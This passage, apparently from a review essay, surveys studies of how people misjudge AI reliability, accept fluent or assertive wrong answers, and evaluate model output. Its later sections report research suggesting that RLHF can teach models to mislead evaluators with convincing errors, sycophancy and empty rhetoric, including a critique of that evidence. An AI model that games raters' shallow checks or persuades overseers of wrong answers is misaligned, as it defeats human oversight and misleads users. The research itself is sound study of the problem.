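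In a further experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI. After each decision, they learned whether their choice had got it right. These were the success rates:

| Problems | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. But someone who sees the AI do far better on hard problems may conclude that it is more capable in general, and so better at easy ones too. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Over 10 problems of each kind, using the AI throughout would give about 13.2 right answers, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best plan. Participants never saw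 how the option they rejected would have done, so those who stopped using people early had little chance to notice that people did better on the easy problems.

Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents mistakes by Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Each parent saw either understandable or bizarre mistakes, which other parents had rated as equally useless. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is understandable, but one about the best brand of baby food is bizarre. Bizarre mistakes reduced trust in Dewey 75% more than understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen bizarre mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Very few in either group went on to use it (about 6 and 15 people).

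Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because Dewey answers most questions well. But the participants didn't know that. Bizarre mistakes might usually be a sign of a poor chatbot, even if they weren't for Dewey, and an experiment with one chatbot can't show whether they are.

People project human choices onto AI, as well as human ideas of what is difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

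### Do people learn where AI fails?

People may overestimate AI at first and still overestimate it somewhat after seeing the results. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, in sets of 12. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Participants who got no feedback expected the other person to score 0.8 points more than they did, and the AI 3.0 points more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from subject to subject.

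The researchers had chosen AI models that scored about as well as the people in the comparison. With feedback, participants' estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. The experiment took place in January 2023, so expectations of AI may have changed a lot since.

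The belief that an AI is equally good at everything is compatible with Vafa's finding that most answers didn't affect people's expectations about other questions. A person can expect an AI to be good at both art history and mathematics without treating its answer about a painting as evidence of its ability in algebra.

Larger amounts of experience do carry over from one subject to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about images. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This carry-over wasn't reasonable in the experiment, because a script fixed the AI's accuracy separately for each task. Some carry-over is reasonable in everyday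 life, since a company that builds a good grammar checker may also build a good trip planner.

Within a task, participants revised their estimates about half as much as they should have. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a standard formula for learning from successes and failures:

new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the starting belief, S is how many past trials that belief is worth, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers seen since. Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should drop to 7/11, or about 64%, after one wrong answer. Someone who revised half as much would drop only to about 67%.

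But few people made such small revisions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change after feedback. When participants did change an estimate, they changed it by about as much as the formula recommends. This comparison leaves out every time they failed to react, so it doesn't show that they were good learners. Participants may also have learned something without changing their estimate, because someone who thinks in round figures may become slightly less confident and still answer "70".

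### Are easy questions safe?

If an AI made errors only on questions that people find hard, users could trust it with easy ones and check the rest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether such a safe range existed. Their 32 models, dating from 2020 to 2023, included OpenAI's models from early GPT-3 to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and the open BLOOM models. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and everyday tasks such as rearranging a schedule.

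In the first of two human studies, participants judged how hard such questions were and tried to answer some themselves. The researchers used the results to score every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that participants would expect to get it wrong. They also found simple features that matched these expectations, such as how many times a sum requires carrying a digit, or how many letters an anagram has.

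The models made more errors on questions that people considered hard, but they also failed on very easy ones, and newer models still did. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions from easy up to medium difficulty.

Newer models were also less likely to avoid a question. Early models often gave a non-answer, which at least warned the user. Later models usually gave a plausible answer, right or wrong, and GPT-4 almost never declined. Later models rarely became much more cautious as questions got harder.

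In the second human study, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or not an answer, or said they were unsure. A range of questions would be safe if models seldom made errors there, or if people seldom accepted the errors that remained. Zhou and colleagues found only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams to be safe.

Anagrams are much easier to check than to solve. Anyone can confirm that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq" by comparing the two. But if a model names the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, nothing in the name shows whether it is right. An evaluator therefore needs to know how hard an answer is to check, which can be very different from how hard the question is to answer.

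The models made more errors on harder questions, but participants didn't reject more of the answers. They could tell which questions were hard, yet they often accepted wrong answers to them. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors.

Zhou found that human difficulty predicted the models' errors, while Dreyfuss and Raux found no such relation. This may be because Zhou's questions covered a much wider range of difficulty than a school test does, from trivial questions to sums with 100-digit numbers. An evaluator can reasonably expect more errors on very hard questions, but that doesn't make it safe to skip checking the easy ones.

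### What newer models get wrong

The models in these experiments are now outdated, and some of their best-known weaknesses are gone. Zhou and colleagues gave "Add 3913 and 92" as an example of a simple request that could still go wrong. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 newer models averaged 100% on addition. They did worse on tasks that take people less thought, such as counting zeros in an image or copying a string of characters exactly. When copying, they tended to change special characters and spaces without indicating it, and an evaluator could easily miss these changes. Someone who learned to distrust a chatbot's arithmetic may now check its sums but not notice its copying errors.

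People can still do far better than models, especially on visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 problems, such as counting faces or tangled loops. GPT-5.5 did best of the models with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. These puzzles are unusual, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the models make mistakes in ordinary text.

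*CogToM* (2026) tested how well models reason about what people see, think and want. On most kinds of question, models did well when human experts agreed on the answer, and worse otherwise. But on some questions that the experts found obvious (more than 90% agreement), the models averaged only 30–80% accuracy. They averaged below 30% on questions about what someone can perceive, even though the experts agreed on every answer.

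*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that the questions that were difficult for 21 models didn't match those that were difficult for students. Part of the reason is that the models got most of the questions right, which leaves few errors to compare. The paper proposes measures for two ways that human expectations can fail. The "savant rate" is the share of the hardest third of questions for humans that more than 90% of models solve. The "brittleness rate" is the share of the easiest third for humans that fewer than half of the models solve. Brittleness is more dangerous for oversight because people are least likely to check answers to easy questions.

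Users can't tell from a high average score where these weak spots are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that how much users benefit from an AI system depends on whether they can find the tasks it does reliably, which they can't see in advance. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that the kind of failure can be as unexpected as where it occurs. Its example is an AI that builds a sophisticated chess app but includes impossible endgames. A reviewer who expects the mistakes human programmers make might test the buttons but not check the positions on the board.

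Users can't rely on models to predict their own failures either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, but all were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Claude models did improve. After failures, some models, but not all, became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to attempt.

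## Why do raters accept fluent answers that are wrong?

Raters can see at a glance whether an answer reads well, but checking whether it is true takes work and often knowledge they don't have. They therefore tend to treat good writing as a sign of accuracy, and language models have made that sign much less reliable.

### How fluency comes to stand in for accuracy

Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten factual claims. Reading it takes a minute, while looking up every claim might take twenty. Even someone who knows nothing about medicine can tell from the first sentence that the answer is fluent. In human writing, fluency is some evidence of accuracy, because people who take care over their sentences often take care over their facts, and people who don't understand a subject tend to write about it vaguely or awkwardly. A language model can produce equally smooth sentences whether the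 facts are right or wrong.

Fluency can mislead a rater in two ways. It makes the answer seem more likely to be true, and so it also makes checking seem less worthwhile. A check is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the rater's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. (This assumes that a check always finds the error.) If L is ten times c, the rater should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

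A rater may believe that 20% of awkward answers and 5% of fluent ones are wrong, when the true rate is 20% for both. If the rater therefore checks every awkward answer and accepts every fluent one unchecked, the rater will find errors only in awkward answers. This will seem to confirm the belief that fluent answers are more reliable.

Someone who earns a fixed amount per answer has even less reason to check, because checking lowers their hourly pay and a mistake may have no consequences for them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. If error checking paid the same hourly rate, the typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on two answers, despite being told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

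### Smooth mistranslations

Machine translation was an early test of this mechanism, because people who need a translation usually can't read the original. They can judge whether the translation is fluent, but not whether it is correct. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated "good morning" in his post as "attack them".

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 Americans five translated news passages that supposedly came from one system. Everyone saw the same three good translations first. The fourth was a good translation for 29 people, a clumsy one for 32, and a fluent one with the wrong meaning for 28. Participants rated their trust in the system after reading each translation and again after seeing a human translation of the same passage.

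Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, but by only 0.21 after the smooth mistranslation. The smaller drop wasn't reliably different from the change among people who saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel misled once they saw the human version. But participants trusted the mistranslated passage itself about as much after seeing the human version (3.11) as before (3.00).

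The human translation showed participants what the original said, so not knowing the original language can't fully explain why they still trusted the system. But they may not have compared the two translations closely, and the survey didn't check whether they had understood the human one. Trusting a bad translation also had no consequences for them.

It was partly reasonable to distrust the clumsy passage. Half of the people who had understood all the good translations misunderstood this one, and a translation that readers can't follow is of little use. The groups also differed before they saw these passages. 57% of those given the smooth mistranslation already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those given the clumsy one. The study used only one passage of each kind, so the result is suggestive at best.

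Relying on fluency may have made sense at the time. Only about 1% of the segments in a large 2016 translation contest were fluent but wrong, and earlier evaluations had found that fluency and accuracy scores were highly correlated. But those scores also came from people, so if smooth wording makes a translation seem more accurate, that bias would have produced some of the correlation.

### Assertive answers

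By 2023, grammatical mistakes in chatbot answers were so rare that answers differed little in fluency. Hosking and colleagues tested whether other features of style affected how many errors raters found. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. For some answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". For others, they asked for simple or complex language. A separate group of crowdworkers confirmed that the instructions changed the style as intended.

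Crowdworkers then marked the answers for several kinds of error. The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers really contained, so the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves, and used their own verdicts as the "expert" ones. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, or an inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article:

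| Style | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: experts | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The figures leave out answers that refused the request, which the cautious instruction made much more common (24%, up from 3.5%).

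Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the experts in every style of answer. They reported more than half as many as the experts in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in those written without an instruction, while the experts found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers seem to have taken an uncertain tone as a sign of error, although the cautious answers were, if anything, more accurate.

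The experts' figures in that comparison are uncertain. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 answers per style, which would mean 12 factual errors in 59 ordinary answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Differences that small could be due to chance. The experts also knew what the study was testing. But even if every style contained the same share of errors, crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones.

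Lack of knowledge can't explain all the misses. To find an inconsistency, a crowdworker only had to compare the answer with the request on the same screen. The experts found inconsistencies in 19.3% of the assertive answers, and the crowdworkers in 2.6%. Repetition is even easier to check, yet the experts found it in 10.5% of them and the crowdworkers in 1.2%. If the researchers combined several crowdworkers' marks by majority, as they did in an earlier experiment, the crowdworkers' figures leave out some errors that only one person noticed.

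Complex language seems to have affected judgements of fact less than confident language did. Crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

In the earlier experiment, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression apparently affected their ratings of unrelated qualities. An assertive tone may similarly create a good impression that raises ratings of factual accuracy.

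Assertive answers also received higher marks for overall quality (r = 0.68), though better answers may have sounded more assertive. Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. It was the only model in the comparison that the researchers describe as trained with RLHF, but this is weak evidence about RLHF because the models differed in many other ways.

### Long answers and missing steps

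Evaluators with experience of AI can still be impressed by appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three communication-technology researchers rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat over three rounds. Two colleagues rated the same answers independently, then reviewed the three evaluators' scores and comments.

The evaluators tended to reward length and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. One complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. Evaluators also mixed up criteria they were supposed to score separately, for example by judging an answer's correctness by how detailed it was.

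Raters rarely reported misplaced or irrelevant information. One request was for a cherry blossom trip to Japan, with travel possible only in mid-May. Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May.

In the last round, the questions were about things that didn't exist, and the evaluators had a simple form for reporting errors. When asked about changes in a fictitious "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", Gemini correctly said that the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, based on other documents. None of the evaluators reported this. The failure is fairly mild because the answer began with the correction, and the study is too small to show how often evaluators miss such errors. The study also didn't compare long and short versions of the same answer, so length may not have caused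 the high scores.

An error can be especially hard to see when it consists of something missing, because the remaining text may read perfectly well. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. With the verdict came a chain of reasoning, which was either sound or contained one deliberate flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

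| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants' sensitivity (d′), which accounts for false alarms on sound reasoning, was about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Readers can compare the two statements in a contradiction and check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what the argument needed. Some participants may also have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to mention, which would make their silence reasonable.

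People who missed a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported the flaw gave an average of 1.99. People who distrusted the system from the start may have read more critically, so this doesn't prove that finding the flaw lowered their trust.

The researchers also changed a few words in each chain of reasoning to make its tone hedged, neutral or confident. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages seem to include chains without errors, since the average for flawed chains alone would be about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning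 from sound reasoning.

### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that a source's past mistakes made people wary of its fluent answers only when somebody told them about the mistakes.

Students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer even if it was false. In the first four conversations, some students had an assistant that always argued for the right answer, while others had one that always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student. This is how often it changed the student's mind in that last conversation:

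| Student's confidence in own answer | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 20%) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Low (about 20%) | No | 90% | 89% |
| High (about 95%) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| High (about 95%) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The high-confidence rows are stronger evidence, because those students had all started with the correct answer and the researchers randomly chose who received feedback.

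The assistant's explanations made a large difference. Some confident students received only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong changed the minds of 16% of students with this message and 48% with a conversation. The conversations also included reasons, replies to objections and sometimes flattery, so the study can't show how much fluency alone contributed.

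Students noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the high-confidence experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true claims they had disagreed with, but only 48% of the false ones. But resisting a false claim didn't make them warier of the assistant later. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

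Even students who learned that the assistant was always wrong couldn't tell why. On seven-point scales, they gave similar ratings to the possibilities that it had made honest mistakes (5.7) and that it had instructions to mislead them (5.9).

These students were asking for advice and earned nothing for being right, whereas a rater's job is to judge the answer. The assistant was also trying to persuade them, while most chatbots that give a wrong answer are not. But any rater who never learns which accepted answers were wrong lacks feedback, much as the students did.

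### Lack of time, lack of knowledge or a false belief?

A rater who accepts a fluent error may have lacked the time to check it, lacked the knowledge to recognise it, or held a false belief about what errors look like. Only the last is a folk theory. The three can combine, because a rater without time or knowledge has to rely on cues, and a false belief then leads them to rely on the wrong ones.

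Time clearly limits some evaluators, such as those in Wen and colleagues' experiment who had three minutes to consult a long passage. But people often don't use the time they have. Jones's students could talk to the assistant for up to five minutes, but in the experiment with low-confidence questions and feedback they stopped after 1.2 minutes on average. They may have been unwilling to make more effort. In the first three experiments, students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

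Zhou and colleagues found that people, most of them not experts, often accepted wrong answers even to questions they recognised as hard. Jones and colleagues found that students who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but were no harder for an AI assistant to talk out of their answers. Confidence in a particular answer did help. When students were 90% confident, the assistant was about 17 percentage points less successful at arguing for a false answer than for a true one, compared with about 1 point when they were 50% confident. But 45% of the answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

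The clearest case of a false belief comes from a task that required little knowledge. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to see how the model reached its conclusion. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which sentences in the reasoning influenced later ones. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate the next sentence. If the meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence.

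In one example, the problem is how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader might expect it to be an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The model could still produce the distance after the restatement was removed, because the distance also appears in the problem itself.

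Eighty graduates answered 50 such questions, each with four options. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The underlying problems were school arithmetic. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a difference.

On half of the questions, at least 50% of readers chose the same option, so they weren't just guessing. The most popular option on those questions was right only 40% of the time. As with Jakesch's readers of online profiles, this agreement without much accuracy suggests that readers shared a wrong belief. They presumably expected the model to use its sentences as a person would, basing each conclusion on the statements that logically support it.

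This belief about how a model works needn't make anyone worse at finding a wrong answer. Someone who misjudges which sentence led to "60 meters" can still check the multiplication. The danger arises when an evaluator treats a sensible-looking argument as proof that the model reached its answer sensibly.

Levy and colleagues also found no relation between accuracy and the time spent on a question. That doesn't rule out lack of time, because people may spend longer on questions they find difficult, which could hide a real benefit. To separate the explanations, researchers need to change one thing at a time and assign participants at random:

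| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | The time allowed | More time leads to fewer misses |
| Lack of knowledge | Access to the source or to a specialist's notes | Better information leads to fewer misses |
| False belief about errors | The wording, with the facts unchanged | Raters miss more errors in the fluent version even with enough time and information |

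Any such experiment must also include correct answers. Otherwise, raters who have simply become more suspicious will look as if they have become better at finding errors.

The most informative experiment would vary fluency, time and access to a source together. Suppose that raters with one minute and no source accept 60% of fluent errors and 40% of awkward ones. If ten minutes and a source reduce both figures to 10%, raters relied on fluency only because they couldn't check the facts. If the figures fall to 35% and 15%, raters still rely on fluency even when they can check.

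The belief that fluent answers are more accurate might still be reasonable outside the experiment. When researchers write a fluent and an awkward version of every error, wording no longer helps participants spot errors, but participants can't know that. To show that the belief is false, researchers must also measure whether the AI system's fluent answers are more accurate than its awkward ones. Hosking and colleagues did something like this for tone by counting actual errors, but their instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone. Park and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed only a few words, but they didn't vary participants' time or information.

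A more direct test is to tell evaluators what kinds of error to look for. If a false belief is the problem, they should find more errors without extra time or knowledge of the subject. Park and colleagues tried this with AI models. When asked a general question about errors, the models detected 31% of the missing steps. When the prompt described the types of error, they detected 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. When the prompt focused on missing steps alone, detection rose to 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The study's human participants received only the general question.

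## Does training on human ratings remove only the errors raters look for?

Training on human ratings rewards a model for avoiding the errors that raters notice. The model is not penalized for errors they overlook, so those may survive the training or even become more common. In the main experiment on this question, people accepted far more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained than before. But faults in the experiment's set-up make it a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect.

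### Two ways for approval to rise

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. True correctness is whether an answer is right. Human approval is whether a rater with limited time accepts it. The learned reward is the reward model's imitation of that approval. RLHF directly increases only the learned reward. If raters check whether a program crashes but not whether it handles unusual inputs, the learned reward won't penalize programs for mishandling those inputs.

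Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are wrong. Raters catch 40 of the wrong ones and miss 20. Training then changes 30 of the programs that raters would have caught. It might fix them, or it might replace each visible error with one that raters miss. These are the invented results:

| | Before training | Visible errors fixed | Visible errors replaced by hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|
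| Right | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong and rejected | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total accepted | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 33% | 67% | 83% |

Raters accept 90 programs in both cases, so researchers can't tell the cases apart from approval alone. The share of wrong programs that get accepted also rises in both. In the first case, it rises only because the obvious errors are gone, and users get no more hidden errors than before. In the second, users get two and a half times as many. Researchers therefore also have to measure whether the programs are actually correct.

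### More wrong answers accepted

Wen and colleagues measured this on two tasks. In the reading task, which included the question about open-access journals, a small Llama 2 model argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. They could consult passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

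Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. These were the results:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
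|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), one of several later papers that rely on the experiment, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so training can't have caused the rise by fixing the easier questions. The errors themselves had become more convincing, as in the last column of the invented example, and in the first reading set-up evaluators did worse than chance.

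Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the change didn't come from a few gullible people. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

### Programs that passed the evaluators' tests

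The programming task shows most clearly how people's checks can miss errors. Evaluators often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs could also pass every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one comparison, both versions of a program were wrong. The earlier version was clearly structured, so evaluators saw that it was missing a condition. They couldn't follow the later version, so they wrote three tests, which it passed. But it passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.1% for the earlier version.

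Evaluators who look for familiar errors can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. They easily rejected a program about a cinema queue that looked two places back even for the first person in line. Wen and colleagues say such code would crash. But in Python, a program that looks back past the start of a list usually reads from the end instead, so this one was more likely to give a wrong answer without warning.

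But no human rated the programs during training. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule to imitate evaluators, who wrote only a few simple tests each. The rule's verdicts matched evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

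The result is partly a product of the experiment's design, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests should get better at passing them. The evaluators' own tests provide some further evidence, since the model hadn't seen them in training. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward matches shallow checking, but not how closely a reward model trained on real ratings would match it.

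The researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. So reinforcement learning alone didn't make errors this convincing, and the choice of reward mattered.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the models lacked information they needed. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't be used to check it against the passage.

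During training, the language model received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from that excerpt. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Training therefore had little chance to fix errors, and the model could increase its reward mainly by making better arguments.

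They then corrected the set-up that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the learned reward rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. Their own follow-up test doesn't support "entirely". When they put both faults back but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell. So the newer model or the reasoning must have made some difference, and they lacked the computing budget to find out which. Flat accuracy is also compatible with the original claim, which requires only that approval rise much more than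 correctness.

They didn't correct the other two set-ups. In the programming task, they found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense code, which would be another explanation for the unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer either. They added that many companies have to shorten inputs during training, and they stand by their conclusion. The first point is reasonable for a rater who never opens the source, but their own evaluators could search the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it. An appendix to the original paper omits the passage from the reward model's listed inputs, but it also omits it from the language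 model's, so readers could easily have taken this for shorthand.

### What the critique leaves standing

The evidence that the trained model's wrong answers fooled these evaluators still stands, because the evaluators had the full passage and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the experiment. But it is now doubtful that ordinary RLHF caused the effect. If a developer gives both models the relevant text, the trained model may mostly learn to answer correctly.

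Nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors are more convincing than before. Even if they are, people might accept fewer errors overall because the model makes fewer. Suppose evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, accepted errors would still fall from about 24 per 100 answers to about 20.

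Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains one way it can happen. If raters prefer answers that agree with a user's false premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training then increases agreement and reduces accuracy.

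*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate experimental evidence. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the evaluator's top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. These results support the idea that ratings can rise as honesty falls, but they don't measure how often people accept wrong answers.

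### An earlier case with GPT-2

Even without training on ratings, developers can also remove the flaws that people notice. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) examines how GPT-2 picks its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability. If it can pick any of them, it sometimes picks a very unlikely one and produces an odd or contradictory phrase. Developers can prevent this by allowing only the most likely tokens, but the text then overuses common words.

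University students who had first discussed ten examples tried to tell the results from human writing, as did a classifier trained for the task:

| Tokens allowed | Students right | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 79% |
| The most likely ones, up to 96% of the total probability | 77% | 81% |
| The 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |

The strictest setting produced the text that was hardest for students to identify and easiest for software. People notice a nonsensical phrase but miss it when common words appear slightly too often. But the middle setting doesn't fit a simple trend, and each of the students' scores is based on only about 80 judgements of machine text.

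RLHF can leave similar traces. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, found that it improved a small Llama model's answers but also made them longer, more repetitive and easier for software to detect. Both studies are about identifying the source of a text, and overusing common words doesn't make a text wrong. They show that improving what people notice can leave or add flaws people miss, but they don't show that those flaws include factual errors.

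### Votes for length and formatting

Public chatbot rankings provide much larger samples of human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The rating is blind, so a model's reputation can't affect the vote, but the look of its answer can.

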